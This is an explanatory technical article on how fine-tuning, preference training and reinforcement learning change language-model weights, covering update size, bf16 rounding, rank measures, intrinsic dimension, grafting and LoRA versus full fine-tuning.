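The match is close because, when gradients are mostly noise, Adam's running average has two effects that roughly cancel over a long run. It makes each step several times smaller than the learning rate, but it also makes neighbouring steps point the same way.

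Despite the match, the update is partly repeatable. When Altaf repeated the SFT run with a new seed and a new sample of data, the cosine between the two updates was 0.19 on Qwen and 0.42 on SmolLM2. Two random vectors of this length would have a cosine of practically zero. Each weight can move almost at random while hundreds of millions of them share a faint pattern. In SmolLM2, where the two runs agreed more, the weights also moved about 1.6 times as far as random signs would predict.

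### Confirming that the checkpoints are related

The cosine is also a quick test of whether one checkpoint descends from another. For two sets of weights w and w′, it is

Σ wᵢw′ᵢ / (√Σ wᵢ² · √Σ w′ᵢ²),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Altaf calculated it for thirteen pairs of released checkpoints. All seven pairs of a base model and its chat version ("instruct" model) scored at least 0.99. Three models that their developers had trained much further on code or mathematics scored between 0.20 and 0.60 against their bases.

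The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.00 against the main release of its supposed base, and the two don't share an initialisation. Its actual parent appears to be a checkpoint from later in pretraining, which the institute published on a separate branch and which scored 0.995. Without this check, the mistake would have been hard to notice, because the singular values of the difference from the wrong base looked almost exactly like those of the real update.

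### The size of the update

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the norm of ΔW by the norm of W gives the relative size of the update. Altaf measured this ratio over the attention and feed-forward matrices of the released models.

| Change | Relative size |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, base to instruct | 8.1% |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 7.6% |
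| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, from its general base | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from its general base | 92% |
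| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from its general base | 156% |

Turning a base model into a chat model changed the weights by 1 to 13% of their size. In OLMo 2, almost all of the change came from SFT. In the code and mathematics models, the change was about as large as the original weights. Two unrelated matrices of equal size differ by 141% of that size, so "fine-tuning" is a poor description of how the code and mathematics models were trained.

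Within each of the three families, the larger model changed less. An earlier paper, *SPDF* (2023), measured the angle between pretrained and fine-tuned weights in GPT-2 Small and the much larger GPT-3 XL, and also found that the larger model changed less, in almost every layer. It attributes this to larger models learning better representations in pretraining and therefore needing less adjustment. Different learning rates and amounts of data could produce the same trend in the released models, whose training recipes are not fully public.

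### Changes that rounding erases

The 16-bit format bfloat16 (bf16) has eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the software keeps no 32-bit master copy of the weights, rounding erases an update of 0.00002 to a weight of that size. Each step then starts from the same value, so these small updates don't accumulate, and the weight can stay unchanged for thousands of steps.

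Miahi and Belilovsky's rule of thumb is that an update must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a typical step therefore changes only weights smaller than about 0.005. Small steps add up in a master copy until they cross a rounding boundary.

Altaf made this mistake in a first round of experiments. With the weights stored in bf16, 77 to 98% of them never changed, and the measured update was largely a product of rounding. After Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. Counting the weights that are exactly unchanged takes one line of code and should come before any other analysis of ΔW.

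Rounding can also distort ΔW when training used a master copy, because developers usually publish the weights in bf16. In OLMo 2, 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the reinforcement-learning update were exactly zero. Altaf draws no conclusions about preference training from these two updates, since rounding may account for much of the remaining change.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

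Rounding also helps to explain a claim about reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, a category in which they included preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6 to 15% after SFT. The developers had trained every weight and had not used any technique to limit how many changed.

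One study treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This test can miss real changes in weights smaller in magnitude than about 0.002, where neighbouring bf16 numbers differ by less than that tolerance. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight, and found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT.

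Two studies measured some of the same models. For DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.4% of weights unchanged with the fixed tolerance, while Zhu and colleagues reported 53.8% with theirs. For the related DeepCoder, the figures were 70.3% and 45.5%. By either measure, reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but the difference is smaller than the first reports suggested.

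Mukherjee and colleagues concluded from one model that about 70% of its weights were never updated during training. They attribute this sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces, which requires less change. Miahi and Belilovsky studied individual steps in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bf16 value. Their learning rate was 0.000003, at which a typical step changes the stored value only of weights smaller in magnitude than about 0.0008.

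When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which it mostly disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits, although the model performed no better. These results suggest that the sparsity arises because small updates are lost to coarse rounding, not because gradients are absent. Reinforcement learning usually needs low learning rates to remain stable, so the sparsity is common in practice, but it does not show that training affected only a small part of the network.

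Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because the visible changes fall in similar places from run to run. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, the changed positions overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows. Part of the overlap could come from rounding, since changes to small weights are less likely to be rounded away and every run starts with the same small weights.

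SFT can leave many weights unchanged too. Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged, compared with 46.5% for one of their reinforcement-learning models. A count of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence of the type of training unless the learning rate, number of steps and storage format are known.

### Which layers change most

Studies differ on how much the weights change, partly because they measure different things. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned several decoders and measured the norm of the change in each layer's attention matrices. In OLMo 2 13B, it was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily from the middle of the network, and passed 0.10 in the last layer. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) also found larger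 changes towards the top of the network across many supervised fine-tuning runs. But the change about 60% of the way up best predicted how much a model's accuracy improved, so the layers that change most are not necessarily the most important for accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the top layers change more because the gradient shrinks as it propagates back to the lower layers. If they used Adam, that cannot be the full explanation, because Adam divides out the scale of the gradient. Lower layers would then change less only if the signs of their gradients were less consistent from step to step.

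Dividing the change by the size of the weights can reverse which layers appear to have changed most. In BERT, Radiya-Dixit and Wang found that the weights of deeper layers moved further in absolute distance than those of shallow layers but rotated by smaller angles. Within attention, the value and output matrices changed considerably more than the query and key matrices.

How much the vocabulary matrices appear to change also depends on the measure. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025), the embedding table and the output layer changed most when a model learned Tibetan, followed by feed-forward matrices in layers 21 to 23. That ranking uses the total norm of each ΔW, which favours large matrices, and vocabulary matrices are usually the largest in a model of this kind. Learning a new language is also likely to change a model's token vectors. Wu and colleagues instead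 measured the share of weights that changed. They found that the embeddings of their 7-billion-weight models hardly changed, while the middle layers changed most. SFT also changed much of the output layer, but reinforcement learning did not.

The amount of change can vary between layers by more than the factor of two seen in OLMo 2. In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on difficult reasoning problems and added up the absolute weight changes in each layer. The largest total was about six times the smallest.

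Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning updates were spread fairly evenly across the layers, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. Those weights rescale the hidden states and are often close to 1, where bf16 numbers are 0.004 to 0.008 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the stored value of such a weight would change only after more than 600 steps in the same direction, so rounding may explain this exception too. The relative size of each ΔW is a safer measure for comparing layers than its total norm or a count of changed entries.

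### Singular values and rank

The norm shows how large an update is, but not how it is organised. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures the layer's input along one direction vᵢ and adds to the output along one direction uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The squared singular values add up to the update's squared Frobenius norm, or "energy", so each term contributes σᵢ² to it.

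The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, while a full update to an 896 × 896 matrix can have 896. Nearly all the singular values of a full update are above zero, even if only slightly. Researchers therefore use measures of rank that discount small singular values, and these can give very different results.

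Suppose that an update has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. Counting all the values above 1% of the largest gives 100. The stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest pattern,

(10² + 99 × 1²) / 10² = 199 / 100 = 1.99.

The count includes each weak pattern as fully as a strong one, whereas the stable rank mostly reflects how far the strongest pattern dominates. The table shows five measures for this example and for Altaf's SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B. "Noise" is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The last two columns are shares of the highest possible rank, averaged over the model's matrices.

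| Measure | Example with 100 singular values | SFT update | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count above 1% of the largest | 100 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| Entropy effective rank (how evenly the singular values are spread) | 88 | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| Patterns needed for 90% of the energy | 81 | 0.541 | 0.716 |
| Participation ratio (how evenly the energy is spread) | 3.9 | 0.381 | 0.754 |
| Stable rank | 1.99 | 0.097 | 0.436 |

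The SFT update has singular values above 1% of the largest in 97% of the possible directions, which is close to the result for noise. Measured by stable rank, however, the update is 4.5 times as concentrated as noise. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% in noise, and most of the rest is spread across many weaker directions. Raising the threshold for the count from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value widens the gap between the count and its noise value from 2% to 18%.

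The noise column is necessary because even a random matrix has unequal singular values. In a large square random matrix, the largest squared singular value is about four times the average, so the stable rank is about a quarter of its maximum. For a large random m × n matrix, the stable rank is close to mn/(√m + √n)². A stable rank of 0.25 of the maximum could therefore indicate pure noise in a square matrix but considerable structure in a long, thin one.

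The released models show the same mixture. Across the thirteen pairs, the count was between 91 and 99% of the maximum, but the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The "few" strong patterns can still be numerous, since each matrix had, on average, between 22 and 243 singular values above the largest that a random update of the same size would produce.

Earlier reports that fine-tuning is high-rank rely on measures that are strongly affected by the tail. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code. In one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, capturing 90% of the update's energy took about half of the patterns. Even the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, needed 10 to 100 times the rank developers usually choose for LoRA. The required rank rose with more training and was higher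 in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices.

Biderman and colleagues also observed that adding weak random noise to a pretrained matrix produces a spectrum similar to that of full fine-tuning. That comparison uses the whole matrix W + ΔW, in which the much larger W hides the update's strong patterns. They acknowledge that a low-rank solution might still exist and that instruction tuning might produce lower-rank updates than continued pretraining.

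Mukherjee and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning updates as sparse but full-rank, with average ranks between 99.2 and 99.8% of the maximum. An update can be both because changes scattered over a small share of a matrix's entries usually give the update nearly full rank. Their measure also counts weak patterns that rounding can create, so the result does not mean that the update's energy is spread evenly across directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds new dominant singular directions ("intruder dimensions") to the weight matrices.

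### Comparing updates from different training data

The pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B also have a stable rank far below that of noise (0.178), as does the difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints, so a stable rank below noise is weak evidence that instruction tuning has a distinctive shape. To test whether it does, Altaf trained the same models on other text with the same optimizer settings and number of tokens. One control used Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, which kept the vocabulary and word frequencies but removed the sentence structure.

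| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia with scrambled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Instruction tuning (SFT) does not stand out from training on ordinary text. In Qwen, SFT, Wikipedia and code gave almost the same result. In SmolLM2 there were real differences, but SFT fell in the middle. The code runs took fewer steps because Python files are long. Running them for as many steps as SFT moved the code result further away, to 0.114 in Qwen and 0.042 in SmolLM2.

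Training on scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates in both models, with 21% of the energy in a single pattern in SmolLM2. A concentrated update therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has learned something useful. Altaf tested whether the updates from scrambled text simply pushed the model towards frequent words, but the strongest patterns from SFT and code did so too, and the cause of the concentration remains unknown.

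A second control used preference training. After DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, Qwen favoured the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, or 74% with another seed. Swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of the training pairs left no overall preference to learn, and Qwen stayed at chance (51%). The two updates still had the same size and nearly the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055).

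Their directions did differ. The cosine between the two real DPO updates was 0.084, while the cosine between the first real update and the swapped control was 0.040, even though the control used all of the first run's pairs and the second real run shared only 16% of them. Comparing directions can therefore show something about what a model learned that the shape of the singular values does not. But this experiment used only one small model and one swapped run.

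### Unchanged rank and damaged models

Some researchers have used rank to argue that post-training is superficial, in that it mostly teaches a model how to present knowledge it already has. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared released base and instruct models and found that the effective rank of the full weight matrices stayed almost the same, at about 85% of the maximum. Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the effective rank by only 0.13%, and then tested how to interpret that result.

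The test added a random update to the base model, the same size as the real update in every matrix. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%. Giving the random update the same singular values as the real one made no difference, so the damage came from the random update's directions. Some of the damaged models' answers were cut off at the length limit, but even among finished answers only 7 to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model.

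The real update, which was the same size, produced a working assistant that scored 64.5% in its own chat format. Effective rank can therefore stay almost unchanged whether the resulting model is useful or ruined, so neither effective rank nor the relative size of an update can show whether post-training was superficial.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how large a program must be to get strong performance from a model, rather than using weight ranks. Post-training raised SmolLM3's score in mathematical reasoning from 58.4% to 82.8% and greatly reduced the program size needed to reach the model's best results. Beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, larger programs hardly helped. This fits the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, but the post-training data included the tests' training sets,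 which may explain part of the effect.

*Timber* also proposed an edit based on effective rank, which keeps the strongest patterns of the update and shrinks the rest. In Qwen3-0.6B, the cutoff leaves 98.9% of the update's energy untouched. Altaf found that the edit had no measurable effect on GSM8K, where the share of single answers that were correct stayed at 62.3%. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised that share to 65.8%, and raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct from 85.1% to 87.8%.

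The same kind of scaling did not improve average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, although the uncertainty range just includes no change. The chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 46.6% to 54.0%. For this model, the full-strength update was larger than ideal for school mathematics, but no single size was better for both tests.

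## How small a weight change would have been enough

Full fine-tuning with Adam moves almost every weight, whether or not the task requires it. The measured ΔW is the change one training run made, and a much smaller change might have worked as well. Researchers test this by restricting what training can change, or by undoing most of a finished update and checking whether the model still performs the task.

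### Training in a random subspace

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the D pretrained weights, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random D × d matrix. Training changes only z, which starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as pretraining left it. Each entry of z moves all the weights at once, in fixed random proportions. The new output head also gets its values through z, so d is the total count of trained numbers.

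The team tried many values of d. The smallest that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning is called the intrinsic dimension, d₉₀. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5%.

Storing P is impractical because, with 1,000 dimensions for RoBERTa-large, it would take up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used the Fastfood transform, a sequence of sign flips, shuffles and fast mixing steps that acts like a large random matrix. They also tried a version that learns a scaling factor for each layer, and these factors count towards d. The table gives d₉₀ for two paraphrase tasks, the small MRPC and the much larger QQP.

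| Model | MRPC, layer scaling | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer scaling | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

At four bytes per number, the 207 numbers for RoBERTa-large take up 828 bytes. Anyone with the pretrained model and the random seed used to generate P could rebuild the MRPC classifier from these numbers.

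Across eight model families, larger models generally needed fewer dimensions on MRPC. The families also differ in pretraining, so size may not be the only cause. The evidence that longer pretraining lowers d₉₀ is clearer. The team pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d₉₀ every 10,000 steps. On six tasks, d₉₀ fell steadily, and it was consistently lower for easy tasks, such as judging Yelp reviews, than for ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference test.

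The 90% target is lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the smaller model passes with 81%, despite making nearly twice as many errors. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer. In its experiments on small networks, sparse networks chosen using the data often reached a low loss with fewer weights than a random subspace needed. Random projections are hard to optimise in large language models, so *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) counts LoRA's trainable weights instead. Its figures are therefore not comparable with those from 2020.

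On average, a random subspace of 207 dimensions among 355 million weights captures less than a millionth of the squared length of the update that full fine-tuning makes, so training through z must end at a different model. A small d₉₀ means that adequate solutions are common enough around the pretrained weights for a random subspace to contain one. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary training stays within a few hundred dimensions, and a small d₉₀ does not imply it.

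The same gap limits their explanation of why a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples doesn't just memorise them. They derive a bound on how far test error can exceed training error, of order √(d/m), where m is the number of examples. The bound depends on d rather than on the number of weights, which is in the hundreds of millions, but it covers only models trained through z.

### Intrinsic dimension and rank

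A small intrinsic dimension doesn't imply a low-rank ΔW. For one weight matrix, the method produces

ΔW = z₁P₁ + z₂P₂ + … + z_dP_d,

where each Pₖ is a fixed random matrix of the same shape as W. A random matrix almost certainly has full rank, so even d = 1 gives a full-rank update. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, on the other hand, has 8,191 free numbers.

Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to pick an update from a family fixed in advance, while rank counts the linearly independent rows or columns in the update matrix. An update can therefore have high rank, as researchers find after full fine-tuning, even when d₉₀ is only a few hundred. The 2020 figures also don't show that a low-rank update would be enough. Hu and colleagues added that hypothesis when they designed LoRA, and it has to be tested separately.

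### The linearised view

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, offer an account of why small changes can be enough. If the weights move only slightly, a straight-line approximation describes the output:

f(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(θ₀) + J·Δθ,

where f is the score of a label and J holds its derivative with respect to every weight, computed once at the pretrained model. The same approximation applied to f(w) = w² at w = 1 predicts a rise of 0.02 when w grows by 0.01, and the true rise is 0.0201. When w grows by 1, it predicts 2 and the true rise is 3.

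The account also assumes that the derivatives stay about the same throughout training. If both conditions hold, one step of gradient descent on a training text x′ changes the score of another text x by about

−ηχK(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where η is the learning rate and χ is the rate at which the loss on x′ changes with its score. K, the kernel, is large when a weight change that raises the score of one text also raises the score of the other. Fine-tuning then amounts to classifying a new text by weighted comparison with the training texts, using a measure of similarity that pretraining has already fixed. For Adam, Malladi and colleagues replace gradients with their signs, an approximation that holds only early in training.

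Their proof concerns networks of unlimited width and makes the strong assumption that, given a suitable prompt, such a network can already do the task after pretraining. The prompt is a template with a gap for a label word, such as "great" or "terrible" for a film review. This turns the task into predicting a hidden word, so the initial error is small and the weights need only a slight adjustment. A random output head violates the assumption because its first predictions are poor however good the network beneath it is.

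The team tested RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. The kernel classifier came close to prompt-based fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and on eight of them fine-tuning consistently met the team's criteria for linear behaviour. These criteria are loose because the linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The accuracies below are for 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent.

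| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Inference (RTE) | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Question type (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and the inference prompts put "Maybe" between two sentences where it made no grammatical sense. In a direct comparison, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points without a prompt, on tasks where it trailed by only three with one.

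A kernel can also solve a task that fine-tuning solves differently. On AG News, a topic classification task, the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not follow the linear approximation. The most accurate runs used a learning rate too high for the approximation to hold. The evidence for the linearised view is therefore limited to short runs with few examples and a good prompt, all on one small encoder.

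Where the view holds, it explains why training in a small subspace works. Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between a limited number of vectors, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. K consists of dot products between gradients, so projecting the gradients leaves it almost unchanged, and training proceeds much as before. The number of dimensions needed depends on the number of examples and hardly at all on the size of the model.

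### Copying back a few fine-tuned weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, started from finished models and reversed most of the update. Their method, grafting, builds a model from

θ(graft) = γ ⊙ θ(fine-tuned) + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ₀,

where γ contains a 1 for each weight that keeps its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that returns to its pretrained value, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A short optimisation on the task's training data chooses γ, starting from the weights that moved furthest. It never adjusts the weights themselves.

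Copying fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights, or 0.01% of the total, into the pretrained RoBERTa-base was enough to keep at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task. In the larger of two data settings, the average score fell from 92.0 with full fine-tuning to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks, and from 84.3 to 80.9 on sentence-pair tasks. The resulting models were also less overconfident, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 7.5 to 2.5 points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on sentence-pair tasks.

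How far a weight moved was a poor guide to its importance. Grafts made from the weights that had moved most did much worse than optimised grafts of the same size. Grafting only the bias terms also worked poorly, although a new run that trains only the biases works well. The weights a finished run relies on can therefore differ from those that would have been enough if trained alone.

Panigrahi and colleagues also started again from the pretrained model and trained only the weights in the chosen set. On QNLI this gave 87.4%, compared with 84.7% for the graft and 88.0% for full fine-tuning. Training a few thousand weights was nearly enough for the task, but the team needed a full fine-tuning run to find them.

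These results come from models trained with plain gradient descent. After ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW on a single task, small grafts performed badly unless training included a penalty on the total distance the weights moved. A likely reason is that Adam's rescaling of the gradients spreads the learning across the network. Since most developers use AdamW without such a penalty, a typical fine-tuned model probably can't lose 99.99% of its update and still work.

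### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA tests a different restriction, on rank. It replaces a frozen matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 16 trains 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. B starts at zero and A at random. After one step of plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning has made the update −ηG, where G is the gradient for W. LoRA has made

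−η(α/r)²GAᵀA,

which keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along A's 16 random input directions. Later steps can change those directions too.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al.) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, with the learning rate tuned for each method. The table shows each method's best score on programming problems (HumanEval) or school mathematics (GSM8K). At rank 256, LoRA trains 12.5% as many numbers as full fine-tuning does for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

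| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics instructions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3 | 29.3 |

A low-rank update was enough for instruction data, but only at higher ranks than developers usually choose. On code instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8 after four epochs and rank 64 scored 41.7. On mathematics, rank 64 already scored 62.4, perhaps because word problems in English are closer to the pretraining text. With billions of training tokens, even rank 256 fell behind full fine-tuning. On code, LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached after four billion.

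*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this pattern to capacity. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two post-training datasets, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. At high ranks, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

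The capacity argument gives a rough rule for how many weights fine-tuning needs. Earlier work cited in the study found that a network can store about two bits per weight, and memorising text takes about one bit per token. On a model of that size, rank 16 provides about 44 million weights, which can store about 88 million bits. By this rule, that should have been enough for the 73 million tokens of code instructions, but rank 16 scored 14 points below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines says that accurate forecasts are not yet possible.

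LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone, even with the same number of trainable weights (about 250 million). Applying LoRA to both did no better than applying it to the feed-forward matrices alone. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. The study suggests this is because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which is harder to optimise than a single matrix.

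In reinforcement learning, a rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Each attempted answer receives one reward, which carries about one bit of information in the simplest case. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has three million weights.

### Intruder dimensions

Equal scores don't mean that LoRA and full fine-tuning found the same solution. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024, revised 2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. They call a singular vector yⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

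maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. An intruder thus resembles none of the original directions. This is possible even though those directions together span the whole space, because a vector spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

The team looked for intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. LoRA produced them in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256 and in RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, which is high enough to count fairly similar vectors as intruders. The RoBERTa models had nearly the same accuracy on most tasks, so the difference in intruders isn't simply due to one method learning the tasks better.

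In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain that an added pattern becomes a new leading direction, or intruder, only if its singular value exceeds a threshold set by the pretrained matrix. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an update has a norm of 10. If the update is a single pattern, its singular value is 10 and it creates an intruder, but if it is spread evenly over 100 patterns, each has a singular value of 1 and none becomes an intruder. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over many patterns and stays far below the threshold in every layer. Across 9,840 layer scans, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers.

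To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix of a finished LoRA model. They used

W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ,

where σ, u and v are the intruder's singular value and vectors. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting here is the rise in loss on pretraining text that fine-tuning caused. The table gives percentage changes from the unedited LoRA model.

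| Model and task | Rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, QQP | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −33.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, MultiNLI | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7 | −13.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8 | −25.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0 | −46.5 |

Moderately shrinking the intruders removed much of the forgetting with little loss of what the model had learned in fine-tuning, though at low ranks the intruders also held part of that learning. As a control, the team shrank pretrained directions of similar strength, and forgetting increased. The effect therefore depends on which directions shrink, which supports the idea that intruders help cause forgetting in LoRA models.

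Intruders can't explain forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning produces almost none and usually causes more forgetting than LoRA. After training on code instructions, Llama-2-7B averaged 41.4 on three common-sense and science tests with full fine-tuning and 50.9 with rank-64 LoRA. Training on mathematics caused almost equal forgetting with full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA. LoRA can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning when its learning rate is too high, and those runs had many intruders.

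### Which weights to train

*Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters in LoRA further by freezing A and training only some of the entries of B, chosen either at random or by the size of their average gradient over a small sample of examples. One entry of B still affects a whole row of the weight matrix, so this restriction is less severe than training only the same number of individual weights. The table compares the two ways of choosing entries, with 10,000 trained entries in the second row and 50,000 in the others.

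| Training and test | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven benchmarks | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |

Random entries were nearly enough for SFT but failed in reinforcement learning on base models. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how consistent the gradients are. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, gradients from different SFT steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, so almost any set of entries kept moving in a useful direction. In reinforcement learning the average was 0.04. Most entries moved back and forth, and only those with a consistent gradient made progress.

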